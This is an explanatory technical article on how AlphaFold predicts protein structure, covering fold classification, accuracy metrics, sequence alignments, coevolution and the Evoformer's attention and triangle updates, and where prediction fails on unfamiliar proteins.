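# AlphaFold: how it predicts protein structure, and where it fails on unfamiliar proteins

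## What a protein fold is and how predictions are scored

AlphaFold is a neural network that predicts the three-dimensional structure of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. DeepMind, an AI company led by Demis Hassabis and owned by Google's parent Alphabet, entered the first version in a blind prediction test in 2018 and a redesigned version, AlphaFold 2, in 2020. AlphaFold 3, which also handles DNA, RNA and small molecules, followed in May 2024. That October, Hassabis and his colleague John Jumper shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who works on the reverse problem of designing proteins.

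For most proteins, AlphaFold can use both the sequences of related proteins and solved structures with a similar shape. Some proteins lack one or both of these. Telling these cases apart requires a fairly precise definition of "similar shape".

### From residues to folds

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and each amino acid in the chain is called a residue. Living things use twenty standard kinds. Every residue adds the same short run of atoms to the chain's backbone. It also has a side chain, a group of atoms that differs between the twenty kinds and is attached to a backbone atom called the α-carbon. Most measures of accuracy use only the positions of the α-carbons.

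The backbone can rotate about two bonds in each residue, and in long stretches these rotations settle into regular patterns. These include the α-helix, which is a coil, and the β-strand, which is nearly straight. Several strands side by side form a β-sheet, and loops connect the helices and strands. Side chains that mix poorly with water mostly pack into the interior, while charged ones sit on the surface. The Nobel Committee for Chemistry's *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Chemistry 2024* (2024) traces this pattern to the earliest solved structures.

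Long chains usually form several domains, compact units that fold more or less independently. Domains have no formal numerical definition. Sillitoe, Dawson and colleagues (2015), in *The history of the CATH structural classification of protein domains*, report that three automatic methods for finding domain boundaries agreed with one another only about 10% of the time on a hand-checked benchmark. Experts therefore settle the unclear cases.

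The fold of a domain is the overall arrangement of its helices and strands in space, together with the order in which the chain connects them. CATH, a database that sorts domains by structure, is named after its four levels. *The CATH Hierarchy Revisited* defines the first level, class, by whether a domain contains mainly helices, mainly strands, a mixture, or little of either. Architecture describes how the helices and strands are arranged in space, regardless of their connections. Topology also includes the connections, and corresponds to the fold. For example, two domains that each have a sheet with helices packed against one face can share an architecture but differ in topology because the chain runs through the strands in a different order. The last level, homologous superfamily, groups domains that probably descend from a common ancestor.

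There are surprisingly few folds. CATH listed about 1,300 in 2015, and ten "superfolds" accounted for nearly half of all the domain relatives that CATH's founders counted in 1994. The main table in *CATH v4.4* (Waman, Bordin and colleagues, 2024) lists 1,472 folds among 601,493 domains from experimental structures. The abstract gives 2,078, but 479 of those appear only in AlphaFold's predictions and remain hypothetical until an experiment confirms them. Excluding them still leaves about 130 more folds than the table lists. By either count, a newly solved protein usually has a known fold, and any test on new folds has few cases. Sillitoe and colleagues also describe some crowded regions of fold space as very nearly continuous, so whether a fold is new depends partly on where one sets the boundary between folds.

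### Relatives, known structures and the size of the search

Two proteins are homologs if they descend from the same ancestor. Their sequences drift apart faster than their structures do. All globins, the family of oxygen-binding proteins that includes myoglobin, keep a common core even where almost no sequence similarity remains. The oldest reliable way to predict a protein's structure is therefore to find a homolog whose structure is already solved and use it as a template. Inferring common ancestry from a shared fold is less reliable, since some proteins with the same fold show no other sign of being related. Helices and sheets can pack together in only a limited number of ways, and some folds have probably evolved more than once.

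Solved structures go into the Protein Data Bank (PDB), a public archive and AlphaFold's main source of training examples. RCSB PDB's *PDB Statistics* lists 147,330 entries at the end of 2018 and 245,392 at the end of 2025. Biologists have identified more than 200 million protein sequences, so the archive has roughly one entry per thousand sequences. The share of proteins with a solved structure is smaller, because some proteins have several entries.

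In experiments that won him a Nobel Prize in 1972, Christian Anfinsen found that an unfolded protein returns to its original shape, which means that its sequence largely determines its structure. In principle, the structure could therefore be computed from the sequence, but there are far too many possible shapes to try them all. If each of the 99 links in a 100-residue chain could take just three positions, the chain would have 3⁹⁹, or about 10⁴⁷, conformations. Trying one every picosecond would take about 10³⁵ seconds, while the universe is only about 4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. Real proteins often fold within milliseconds, so they cannot be searching at random, as Cyrus Levinthal argued in 1969. Simulating the physics avoids a random search, and by 2010 David Shaw's group had folded several small proteins this way, but larger ones required too much computing. The methods that succeeded predict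 the final structure without simulating the folding process.

### Measuring the error

Suppose a prediction and an experimental structure are both in hand. The simplest comparison lays one over the other as closely as possible, measures the distance $d_i$ between the two positions of each α-carbon, and takes the root-mean-square deviation:

$$\text{r.m.s.d.} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2}$$

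The r.m.s.d. is measured in ångströms (Å). An ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, and a carbon atom is about 1.4 Å wide. Because the calculation squares the distances, a few badly placed residues can dominate the result. A model with a perfect core and one misplaced tail may have the same r.m.s.d. as a model that is wrong everywhere.

The global distance test (GDT) avoids this by counting the α-carbons that can be placed close to their true positions. Its usual version, GDT-TS, averages the percentages that can be placed within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å, so all errors beyond 8 Å lower the score equally. However, Zhang and Skolnick (2004) pointed out in *Scoring Function for Automated Assessment of Protein Structure Template Quality* that the GDT of unrelated structures depends on their length. A GDT of 40 can indicate a significant match for a protein of 400 residues and mean almost nothing for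 one of 40.

Their replacement, the TM-score, gives every residue partial credit that falls off smoothly with distance, on a scale that grows with the protein:

$$\text{TM-score} = \max\left[\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L_{\text{ali}}}\frac{1}{1+(d_i/d_0)^2}\right], \qquad d_0 = 1.24\sqrt[3]{L-15}-1.8$$

Here $L$ is the length of the experimental structure, $L_{\text{ali}}$ is the number of residues compared, and the maximum runs over all ways of superimposing the two structures. For a protein of 100 residues, the cube root of 85 is about 4.40, so $d_0$ = 1.24 × 4.40 − 1.8 ≈ 3.7 Å. A residue in exactly the right place adds 1 to the sum, a residue 3.7 Å away adds 0.5, and a residue 10 Å away adds about 0.12.

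Suppose a model of this protein places 80 residues 1.5 Å from their true positions and the other 20, a loose tail, 10 Å away. If we use one superposition for every measure, for simplicity, the r.m.s.d. is 4.7 Å, GDT-TS is 60 and the TM-score is (80 × 0.86 + 20 × 0.12)/100 ≈ 0.71. A second model with all 100 residues 4.7 Å off has the same r.m.s.d., but its GDT-TS is 25 and its TM-score is 0.38. Most biologists would say that the first model has the right fold and would doubt the second.

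Unrelated structures have an average TM-score of about 0.17, whatever their length. The usual cutoff for "same fold" is 0.5, which comes from Xu and Zhang's *How significant is a protein structure similarity with TM-score = 0.5?* (2010). From about 71.6 million comparisons among 6,684 unrelated proteins, they estimated that a random comparison reaches 0.5 about once in 1.8 million tries. They also checked pairs against the fold labels in CATH and in SCOP, a similar database that experts built largely by hand. The probability that two domains share a label rises steeply around 0.5. The cutoff is a good rule of thumb, but some pairs above it have different folds and some below it have the same fold. The one-in-1.8-million estimate applies to comparisons that slid one chain along another without gaps. A program that searches for the best possible alignment, and then keeps the best hit from a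 whole archive, will reach 0.5 by chance far more often.

All these measures depend on superposition, so they can mislead when a protein has two domains joined by a flexible hinge. The larger domain determines the overlay, and the smaller one looks wrong even if its own structure is perfect. *lDDT* (Mariani, Biasini and colleagues, 2013) describes the local distance difference test, a score that needs no overlay. It uses every pair of atoms from different residues that lie within 15 Å of each other in the experimental structure. The score is the average of the fractions of those distances that the model reproduces to within 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 Å. Among 200 models that the developers built with deliberately wrong folds, the median score was 0.20, so even a model with the wrong fold typically scores well above zero. AlphaFold's confidence score, pLDDT, is the network's estimate of the lDDT of its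 own prediction, on a scale of 0 to 100.

### From coevolution to AlphaFold 2

John Moult and Krzysztof Fidelis founded CASP, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction, in 1994. Every two years, experimenters hold back newly solved structures so that nobody can tune a method to the answers. Prediction groups submit models based on the sequences alone, and independent assessors score them. For two decades the results on the hardest targets were poor, and the best average GDT was still below 40 in 2016.

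Structure prediction had stalled until researchers began to use coevolution. If two residues touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one may disrupt the contact and a mutation in the other may restore it. When enough homologs are aligned in a table, with matching positions in the same column, the columns for those two residues therefore tend to change together. Early methods predicted false contacts because some correlations are indirect. If A touches B and B touches C, then A and C also appear correlated, even if they don't touch. Predicted contacts improved quickly once researchers learned to separate direct from indirect correlations.

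AlphaFold 1, described in *Improved protein structure prediction using potentials from deep learning* (Senior, Evans and colleagues, 2020), predicted distances between residues rather than just contacts. A convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, took in the sequence and its alignment and estimated the probability that the distance between each pair of residues fell within each of a series of ranges. A separate procedure converted these probabilities into an energy-like function, lowest where the predicted distances were satisfied, and adjusted the backbone angles step by step to reduce it. Most of the accuracy came from the predicted distances. Without them, the average TM-score on the developers' test set fell from about 0.64 to 0.27. At CASP13 in 2018, the system reached a TM-score of 0.7 or more on 24 of the 43 domains for which assessors found no clear template, compared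 with 14 for the next best group.

AlphaFold 2 was a different network that used attention instead of convolution. Attention lets each item in a set, such as each residue in a chain, gather information from all the others in proportion to a computed relevance. From the features of each item $i$, the network calculates a query $q_i$, a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, which are all vectors. It scores the match between one item's query and another's key as $s_{ij} = q_i \cdot k_j/\sqrt{c} + b_{ij}$, where $c$ is the length of the vectors and $b_{ij}$ is an optional bias. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, $a_{ij} = e^{s_{ij}}/\sum_m e^{s_{im}}$, and item $i$ receives the weighted sum of the values, $\sum_j a_{ij}v_j$. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and adding a bias of 2 to the third score raises its weight to 0.42.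 The bias can therefore bring in outside information about which items matter to each other. AlphaFold 2 uses it to include what the network has computed about pairs of residues when it processes the alignment.

*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that AlphaFold's median backbone error over 87 domains at CASP14 in 2020 was 0.96 Å, against 2.8 Å for the next best method. Both figures are r.m.s.d. over the best-fitting 95% of residues, so stray tails don't dominate them. An error of 0.96 Å is less than the width of a carbon atom, and for most targets AlphaFold's error was comparable to the experimental uncertainty. DeepMind did not enter the next CASP, in 2022, but most of the groups that did used AlphaFold or tools that incorporate it.

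### Two ways for a protein to be unfamiliar

CASP13 had 43 hard domains with no clear template, but the assessors identified only six new folds among them. The rest had folds already in the PDB, sometimes in proteins with no detectable relation to the target. A protein can therefore lack a solved homolog and still have a known fold. The number of sequenced relatives varies separately, so a protein with a known fold may have many relatives or few, and so may a protein with a new fold.

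| | Similar fold already in the PDB | No similar fold in the PDB |
|---|---|---|
| Many sequenced homologs | Myoglobin | A widely sequenced family whose first solved structure reveals a new fold |
| Few or no homologs | Dahiyat and Mayo's redesigned zinc finger, 1997 | Top7, as of 2003 |

The two designed proteins in the lower row come from the Nobel Committee for Chemistry's account. Bassil Dahiyat and Stephen Mayo kept the backbone of a zinc finger, a small natural motif that normally needs a metal ion to hold its shape, and had a computer choose a sequence that would fold the same way without the metal. Only 6 of the 28 residues match the original. Baker's group designed Top7, a 93-residue protein, to have a fold absent from the PDB, and its sequence resembled no other in the databases.

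A protein can be unfamiliar to AlphaFold because it has few homologs or because its fold is new. A protein with few homologs has a shallow alignment with little or no coevolution signal, though its sequence may still suit a fold that is common in the training data. If a natural protein has thousands of homologs but a new fold, the alignment may indicate which residues touch, but the training data contain no example of the overall arrangement. Designed proteins have no evolutionary history, so if one also has a new fold, a failed prediction could come from either cause.

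Top7's crystal structure has been public since 2003, so its fold is no longer new to a network trained on later releases of the PDB. Whether a fold counts as new depends on the training cut-off (the release date after which developers excluded structures) and on how much similarity to an older structure the test allows.

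## How related sequences become the network's input

A user needs to give AlphaFold 2 only a protein's sequence. Before the neural network runs, conventional search programs collect homologs, line them up in a multiple sequence alignment (MSA), and look for solved structures that can serve as templates.

Human myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, is a convenient example. It has 153 residues, and many animals have a version of it. The technical walkthrough *AlphaFold2 Deep Dive Part 2* uses it to illustrate the main steps of the search.

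### Four databases and two search programs

Jumper and colleagues searched four databases. UniRef90 holds catalogued protein sequences and merges those at least 90% identical. MGnify holds sequences that researchers read directly from the DNA in samples such as soil or seawater, often without knowing which organism they came from. Uniclust30 and the Big Fantastic Database (BFD) group sequences into families at about 30% identity. BFD, which the team built, has about 66 million families covering 2.2 billion sequences.

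The first round of clustering for BFD gave 345 million clusters, and to save computing the team dropped the roughly 82% that had fewer than three members. If a protein has few known relatives and all of them were in dropped clusters, a search of BFD could miss them, though UniRef90 or MGnify might still have them.

The search programs compare profiles rather than plain strings of letters. A profile gives the probability of each amino acid at each position, along with the chance that a residue is missing or an extra one appears. For UniRef90 and MGnify, AlphaFold 2 uses jackhmmer, which builds a profile from the query and scores every database sequence against it. jackhmmer can rebuild the profile from its hits and search again, but AlphaFold 2 runs only one pass, so the profile reflects only the query and general statistics about which amino acids tend to replace which.

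AlphaFold searches BFD and Uniclust30 with HHblits, which compares the query's profile with a profile of each protein family, adds the sequences from the families that match, and repeats this for three rounds. With the family profiles, HHblits can detect relatives that have drifted too far for jackhmmer's single pass to find. For example, nearly every globin has a histidine at the position that holds the iron atom, so a match there counts for much more than a match at a position that varies freely.

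Both programs judge a match by its E-value, the number of equally good matches that chance alone would produce in a database of that size. According to the University of Virginia's *Pipeline and Architecture*, AlphaFold keeps the best 10,000 matches from UniRef90, the best 5,000 from MGnify, and all of them from the two family databases. Jumper and colleagues tuned the searches to miss as few homologs as possible, so some spurious matches get in. The network was trained on alignments that also contained such matches.

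The searches can take several hours for one protein, while the network takes about a minute per model for 384 residues. Later software has mostly changed the search tools but kept the same overall approach. OpenFold3, an open reimplementation of AlphaFold 3, still stacks the alignments from several databases under the query sequence, according to OpenFold's *Understanding Precomputed MSA Handling*.

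### What an alignment looks like

The first 14 positions of human myoglobin and three of the homologs that HHblits found for the walkthrough line up like this:

```
Human      GLSDGEWQLVLNVW
Ferret     GLSDGEWQLVLNVW
Alligator  QLSDQEWKHVLDIW
Lungfish   -LSEVQWNELLAFW
```

Each letter stands for a residue (G is glycine, W is tryptophan), and the dash marks a residue that the lungfish sequence lacks. Each column corresponds to a residue in the human protein. If a homolog has a residue with no human counterpart, the alignment omits it from the columns and records it separately. The lungfish has one such residue just after position 14.

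Columns 7 and 14 contain tryptophan in all four species, so the protein probably tolerates few other amino acids there. Columns 1 and 5 both change from glycine to glutamine in the alligator, but one joint change could easily be a coincidence. The full alignment has over a thousand sequences and includes haemoglobins and other members of the globin family as well as myoglobins.

### Coevolution in two columns

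Joint changes become informative when they recur, since they may reflect the coevolution of two residues that touch. Arginine (R) carries a positive charge and glutamate (E) a negative one, so a touching pair can trade places and still attract each other. Over time a family might come to look like this:

| Sequence | Column *i* | Column *j* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | E |
| 2 | R | E |
| 3 | E | R |
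| 4 | E | R |

Mutual information measures how much one column reveals about the other:

$$I(i;j) = \sum_{a,b} p_{ij}(a,b)\,\log_2\frac{p_{ij}(a,b)}{p_i(a)\,p_j(b)}$$

Here $p_i(a)$ is the frequency of residue $a$ in column $i$, and $p_{ij}(a,b)$ is the frequency of $a$ and $b$ appearing together in one sequence. In the table, each residue has a frequency of ½ in each column. The pairs R–E and E–R also have a frequency of ½, where independent columns would give ¼. The mutual information is therefore 2 × ½ × log₂(½ ÷ ¼) = 1 bit, which here means that knowing one residue determines the other. If all four combinations were equally common, every logarithm would be log₂ 1 = 0, so the mutual information would be 0. If three sequences in four had opposite charges and the rest had matching ones, it would be 0.19 bits.

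Two residues that never change also score 0, even if they touch. Myoglobin's conserved tryptophans therefore contribute nothing to a measure of this kind.

With only four sequences, a perfect score means little, because two unrelated columns that each contain two Rs and two Es in random order will score 1 bit one time in three. With twenty sequences, and ten Rs and ten Es in each column, the chance drops to about 1 in 92,000. Myoglobin has 11,628 pairs of positions, so a shallow alignment will produce many false signals and a deeper one far fewer.

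Adding more sequences doesn't remove indirect correlations. Suppose A touches B and B touches C, each position has one of two equally common types of residue, and each contact keeps its two residues matched in 90% of sequences. A and C will then match in 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of sequences without touching. Their mutual information is 0.32 bits, compared with 0.53 for each real contact. A weaker real contact elsewhere, matched in 80% of sequences, has only 0.28 bits, so a ranking by mutual information would put the false contact above it.

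Shared ancestry causes a similar problem. The chance calculation for twenty sequences treated them as independent, but homologs never are. Suppose a gene duplicated long ago, and the two copies came to differ at 20 positions before they spread. If 50 sequences descend from each copy and have kept those differences, all 190 pairs among the 20 positions score 1 bit, whether or not the residues touch. Each position changed only once, so the 100 sequences amount to a single observation. Arcadia Science's *MSA-based pLMs encode evolutionary distance but don't reliably exploit it* (2025) suggests that this remains a difficulty for newer networks that read whole alignments, which encode how distantly sequences are related but don't use this information reliably.

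During training, AlphaFold 2's developers hid or altered random residues in the alignment and had the network restore them. This helps the network learn covariation and family relationships among the sequences, instead of calculating mutual information or any other fixed statistic.

### Counting sequences that differ

Near-duplicates are the easiest part of the ancestry problem to correct. The usual measure of alignment depth, Neff or the effective number of sequences, gives each sequence a weight of one divided by the number of sequences that closely resemble it:

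$$N_{\text{eff}} = \sum_{m=1}^{N}\frac{1}{n_m}$$

Here $n_m$ is the number of sequences in the alignment that are at least 80% identical to sequence $m$, including $m$ itself. Suppose an alignment has 100 sequences, of which 91 are nearly identical and the other 9 resemble nothing else in it. Each of the 91 has a weight of 1/91, so their weights add up to 1. Each of the other 9 has a weight of 1, so Neff is 1 + 9 = 10.

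Published values don't always use the same scale. *NEFFy* (Haghani, Bhattacharya and Murali, 2025) includes an option to divide by the square root of the protein's length, which is common in the field. For a protein as long as myoglobin, this would reduce the 10 to 0.8.

An alignment can also be deep in one place and shallow in another. Jumper and colleagues therefore calculate Neff at each position, counting only sequences that have a residue there, and take the median along the protein. If the nine distinct sequences cover only the first 70 of myoglobin's 153 residues, Neff is 10 for those residues and 1 for the other 83, so the median is 1. Uneven coverage may matter most for long proteins. Haghani and colleagues studied 19 multi-domain proteins from the 2022 CASP and found that individual domains tended to have a higher Neff than the whole chain.

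Because the 80% threshold is a sharp cutoff, two sequences at 81% identity share their weight, while two at 79% count as fully separate. If no two descendants in the duplicated gene family were more than 79% identical, Neff would be 100 and all 190 false signals would remain. Neff is still a useful rough guide, and AlphaFold 2's accuracy falls substantially when the median Neff is below about 30.

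### Templates

To find templates, AlphaFold 2 turns the UniRef90 alignment into a profile and uses HHSearch, a close relative of HHblits, to compare it with PDB70, a clustered set of sequences with solved structures. It keeps up to four templates. For human myoglobin, a similar search in the walkthrough ranked loggerhead sea turtle myoglobin first.

HHSearch compares sequence profiles, so it finds solved homologs but usually misses proteins that have the same fold and no detectable sequence relationship. If a protein has a known fold but no solved homolog, the network has to predict the fold from what it learned in training.

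Jumper and colleagues trained AlphaFold on structures released by 30 April 2018, but for prediction they searched for templates in a copy of the PDB from May 2020. A fold first solved in 2019 was therefore absent from the training data but could still reach the network as a template if the solved protein was a detectable homolog of the query. A test on new folds has to control both the training cutoff and the template date.

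*Deconstructing the Fold with AlphaFold2* describes two ways that templates enter the network. Distances between each template's residues go into the pair representation, the network's array of features for every pair of residues. For each pair, the network computes a weighted average over the templates, so it can use one template for a helix and another for the placement of a distant domain. Each template's rotation angles become extra rows in the MSA representation, alongside the homologous sequences. Some of AlphaFold 2's five trained versions take no templates.

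### The first MSA representation

The raw alignment is too big for the network to process in full. Attention down a column compares every pair of sequences at that position, so 10,000 sequences would need 100 million comparisons per position, while 512 need about 262,000. AlphaFold 2 therefore uses the query and a random selection of other sequences as cluster centres. *AlphaFold2 Deep Dive Part 3* gives the total number of centres as 128 in the main stage of training and 512 in fine-tuning. AlphaFold 2 then assigns each remaining sequence to the centre it differs from at the fewest positions.

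Each residue of each centre starts with 49 numbers. The first 23 identify the residue, with one slot each for the twenty amino acids, an unknown residue, a gap and a hidden residue. Another 23 give the cluster's profile, the frequency of each possibility among its members at that position. The last 3 describe any extra residues that the alignment left out just before that residue, such as the one in the lungfish.

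A learned linear layer converts the 49 numbers into 256 features, and the network adds an encoding of the query's own residue to every row. For myoglobin with 512 centres and no templates, the first MSA representation has 512 × 153 × 256 entries, or about 20 million.

The cluster profiles record how often each amino acid appears in each column, but they lose the coevolution between columns. If half of a cluster's members have R in column *i* and E in column *j*, and the other half have the reverse, the profile shows 50% R and 50% E in both columns, just as it would if the columns varied independently. Only the individual sequences show which amino acids occur together.

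For this reason the extra-sequence stack does more than save computation. It samples more sequences from those that did not become centres and keeps each as a separate row with fewer features. *The Annotated AlphaFold2* (Hayduk, 2026) gives the default as 1,024 sequences. Four blocks process them, each using less computation than one of the main network's 48 blocks. These four blocks pass their results on through the pair representation and do not directly update the main MSA representation.

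### The first pair representation

The pair representation has 128 features for each ordered pair of residues, so for myoglobin its shape is 153 × 153 × 128, or about 3 million entries. Its starting value is a sum of three learned vectors:

$$z_{ij} = a_i + b_j + p_{ij}$$

The vector $a_i$ depends only on which amino acid the query has at position $i$, and $b_j$ only on the one at position $j$. The vector $p_{ij}$ encodes relative position, the difference $i - j$ in the chain. The network limits this difference to between −32 and +32, which leaves 65 possible values. In myoglobin, residues 2 and 7 have a difference of −5. Residues 10 and 60 get −32, and so do residues 10 and 140. Hayduk points out that without this term, the pair representation would not show which residues are neighbours in the chain.

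The formula does not use the alignment, so the pair representation starts with no coevolution information. With twenty amino acids at each position and 65 relative positions, there are only 20 × 20 × 65 = 26,000 possible starting vectors for all the pairs in all proteins. If the two columns of the toy alignment are 40 positions apart, and the query has R in the first and E in the second, their pair starts with the same vector as every other pair in which an arginine comes at least 32 positions before a glutamate.

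On its first pass, the network adds distances from any templates to the pair representation. The extra-sequence stack then adds the first coevolution signal, and the main alignment adds more in each of the 48 blocks, through products of its columns. If the searches found no homologs, the only sequence available to both the stack and the main alignment is the query's own.

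## How attention builds the pair representation

At the start of AlphaFold 2's main network, the Evoformer, the pair representation holds the identities of the two residues in each pair, their separation in the chain, and information from the templates and the extra-sequence stack. The Evoformer turns this into something close to a distance map of the folded protein. Its 48 blocks share one layout but have separately learned weights.

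Each block runs nine operations in a fixed order. Three update the MSA representation, one carries information from it into the pair representation, and the other five refine the pair representation. Every operation computes a correction and adds it to the existing numbers, so a small correction leaves an entry almost unchanged.

In the formulas below, $m_{si}$ is the vector of 256 features for residue $i$ in sequence $s$, and $z_{ij}$ is the vector of 128 features for the ordered pair of residues $i$ and $j$. Each "Linear" is a learned linear layer with its own weights. The formulas leave out the normalization layers, which keep the numbers in a steady range.

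### Row attention with pair bias

The block begins with attention along each row of the alignment. Residue $i$ of sequence $s$ gathers information from every residue $j$ of the same sequence:

$$a_{sij} = \operatorname{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_{si}\cdot k_{sj}}{\sqrt{c}} + b_{ij}\right), \qquad m_{si} \leftarrow m_{si} + \text{Linear}\Big(g_{si}\odot\sum_j a_{sij}\,v_{sj}\Big)$$

The queries, keys and values come from the MSA representation. The network also uses $m_{si}$ to compute the gate $g_{si}$, a vector of numbers between 0 and 1. The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, so the gate can turn down individual features of the result. The network runs several copies of this calculation, called heads, in parallel and combines their outputs.

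A linear layer computes the bias $b_{ij}$, a single number per head, from $z_{ij}$. The bias has no subscript $s$, so it is the same for every sequence in the alignment. This makes sense if the homologs share a fold, because two residues that touch in one of them probably touch in the others.

A bias can have a large effect. Human myoglobin has 153 residues, so if all the dot products for some residue $i$ are zero and there is no bias, every residue gets a weight of 1/153, or 0.65%. If one pair has a bias of 5 and the rest have none, the weight of that pair rises to $e^5/(e^5+152)$, or about 49%. About half of what residue $i$ gathers in every sequence then comes from one other position.

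### From columns to pairs

Column attention works in the other direction. For each position $i$, every sequence $s$ gathers information from all the sequences $t$ at the same position:

$$a_{sti} = \operatorname{softmax}_t\left(\frac{q_{si}\cdot k_{ti}}{\sqrt{c}}\right), \qquad m_{si} \leftarrow m_{si} + \text{Linear}\Big(g_{si}\odot\sum_t a_{sti}\,v_{ti}\Big)$$

Column attention has no pair bias, because it compares sequences and the pair representation describes pairs of residues. It lets a residue's features reflect what the rest of the protein family has at that position. In myoglobin, for example, the histidine that holds the iron atom can acquire features that mark it as almost invariant among globins.

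The MSA transition then processes each $m_{si}$ separately. A linear layer expands the 256 features to 1,024, a ReLU function sets the negative ones to zero, and another linear layer reduces them to 256 again. Attention only takes weighted averages of values, so the block uses the transition to combine the gathered features in more complicated ways, such as "positively charged and in a variable column".

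The outer product mean then moves the result into the pair representation. Two linear layers turn each $m_{si}$ into two shorter vectors, $u_{si}$ for use when the residue comes first in a pair and $w_{si}$ for use when it comes second. The update is

$$z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + \text{Linear}\left(\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} u_{si}\otimes w_{sj}\right)$$

where $S$ is the number of rows. The outer product ⊗ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the other, which gives a table. In AlphaFold 2 the vectors have 32 entries, so the table has 1,024.

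The toy alignment from the previous section shows why this works. Its column $i$ reads R, R, E, E and its column $j$ reads E, E, R, R. Suppose that $u$ and $w$ simply encode the residue, with (1, 0) for arginine and (0, 1) for glutamate. Sequences 1 and 2 then each give a table with a 1 in the R–E cell, and sequences 3 and 4 give a table with a 1 in the E–R cell. The average is the table on the left. The table on the right is what two independent columns with the same composition would give:

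$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 0 \end{pmatrix} \qquad\qquad \begin{pmatrix} \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \\ \tfrac14 & \tfrac14 \end{pmatrix}$$

These tables contain the joint frequencies $p_{ij}(a,b)$ from the formula for mutual information. A linear layer that adds the two opposite-charge cells and subtracts the two like-charge cells would output 1 for the coupled columns and 0 for the independent ones. This number would go into entry $(i, j)$, which would then start to differ from the entries for other pairs of arginine and glutamate at the same separation.

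A linear layer can't distinguish coupling from the effects of column composition, however. Suppose column $i$ is 90% arginine and column $j$ is 90% glutamate, and the two vary independently. Opposite charges then occur in 82% of sequences and like charges in 18%, so the same layer outputs 0.64 even though there is no coupling. The network has to compare the table with what the columns' compositions would produce by themselves, which takes a nonlinear step. The pair transition at the end of the block can provide this step.

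The table also holds information that mutual information discards. The two conserved tryptophans of myoglobin have zero mutual information, but their table has a large entry in the tryptophan–tryptophan cell, and the network can learn how such pairs tend to be arranged in known structures. The real features also contain more than residue identity, because row and column attention have already mixed in information from the rest of the alignment.

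### What a triangle implies

After the outer product mean, each pair has its own evidence, and some of that evidence will conflict. Suppose residues $i$ and $k$ are 5 Å apart and residues $k$ and $j$ are 6 Å apart. Then $i$ and $j$ are at most 5 + 6 = 11 Å apart, which happens when $k$ lies on the straight line between them. They are also at least 6 − 5 = 1 Å apart. In general,

$$|d_{ik} - d_{kj}| \le d_{ij} \le d_{ik} + d_{kj}$$

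One intermediate residue narrows the range of possible distances only a little, but a protein has many residues. If a second intermediate residue is 4 Å from $i$ and 3 Å from $j$, the maximum falls to 7 Å. If a third is 12 Å from $i$ and 6 Å from $j$, the minimum rises to 6 Å. Together, the three place $d_{ij}$ between 6 and 7 Å without any direct evidence about the pair.

Jumper and colleagues designed the next four operations around this idea. They treat the pair representation as a graph in which residues are the nodes and $z_{ij}$ describes the arrow from $i$ to $j$. The reverse arrow has its own entry, $z_{ji}$, which can hold different numbers. Each operation updates one side of a triangle using the other two.

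The triangle multiplicative updates do this with products. The "outgoing" version uses the arrows that leave $i$ and $j$ for a shared residue $k$, and the "incoming" version uses the arrows that reach $i$ and $j$ from $k$:

$$\text{outgoing: } z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + g_{ij}\odot\text{Linear}\Big(\sum_k u_{ik}\odot w_{jk}\Big)$$

$$\text{incoming: } z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + g_{ij}\odot\text{Linear}\Big(\sum_k u_{ki}\odot w_{kj}\Big)$$

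Here $u$ and $w$ are gated linear projections of the pair representation, and $g_{ij}$ is another gate. The outgoing version combines rows $i$ and $j$ of the grid of pairs, and the incoming version combines columns $i$ and $j$.

A product is large only when both of its factors are. If one feature of $u_{ik}$ means "$i$ is within 5 Å of $k$" and the matching feature of $w_{jk}$ means "$j$ is within 6 Å of $k$", a large product is evidence that $i$ is within 11 Å of $j$. The sum adds up this evidence over every residue $k$ in the chain. If the features mean "in contact", the sum counts the neighbours that $i$ and $j$ have in common.

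The same arithmetic could help with the indirect correlations in the previous section. There, A touched B, B touched C, and each contact kept its two residues matched in 90% of sequences, so A and C matched in 82% without touching. If we measure a correlation as the share of matches minus the share of mismatches, the two real contacts score 0.8 and the false one scores 0.64. When $k$ is B, a triangle update for A and C forms the product 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and subtracting this from the false score leaves zero. The same subtraction leaves each real contact with 0.8 − 0.64 × 0.8 ≈ 0.29, so the real contacts stand out. (This ignores the terms in which $k$ is one of the two residues.) The trained network may do something quite different, but the operation has the right form for this calculation.

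### Triangle attention

The multiplicative updates add up the contributions of all residues $k$ with equal weight. Triangle attention lets each pair choose which $k$ matter most. In the "starting node" version, pair $(i, j)$ gathers information from the pairs $(i, k)$, which start at the same residue:

$$a_{ijk} = \operatorname{softmax}_k\left(\frac{q_{ij}\cdot k_{ik}}{\sqrt{c}} + b_{jk}\right), \qquad z_{ij} \leftarrow z_{ij} + \text{Linear}\Big(g_{ij}\odot\sum_k a_{ijk}\,v_{ik}\Big)$$

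The bias $b_{jk}$ comes from the pair representation at $(j, k)$, the remaining side of the triangle. Without this bias, the operation would be ordinary attention along a row of the grid. The triangle inequality suggests why the third side is useful. The distances $d_{ij}$ and $d_{ik}$ can differ by at most $d_{jk}$, so $d_{ik}$ gives $d_{ij}$ to within 4 Å if $j$ and $k$ are 4 Å apart, but gives little information about it if they are 40 Å apart. A bias that favours $k$ near $j$ therefore gives more weight to the pairs $(i, k)$ that are most informative about $d_{ij}$.

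In the "ending node" version, pair $(i, j)$ gathers information from the pairs $(k, j)$, which end at the same residue, with a bias from $(k, i)$. The block ends with the pair transition, which has the same form as the MSA transition but works on each $z_{ij}$, expanding its 128 features to 512 and reducing them back to 128.

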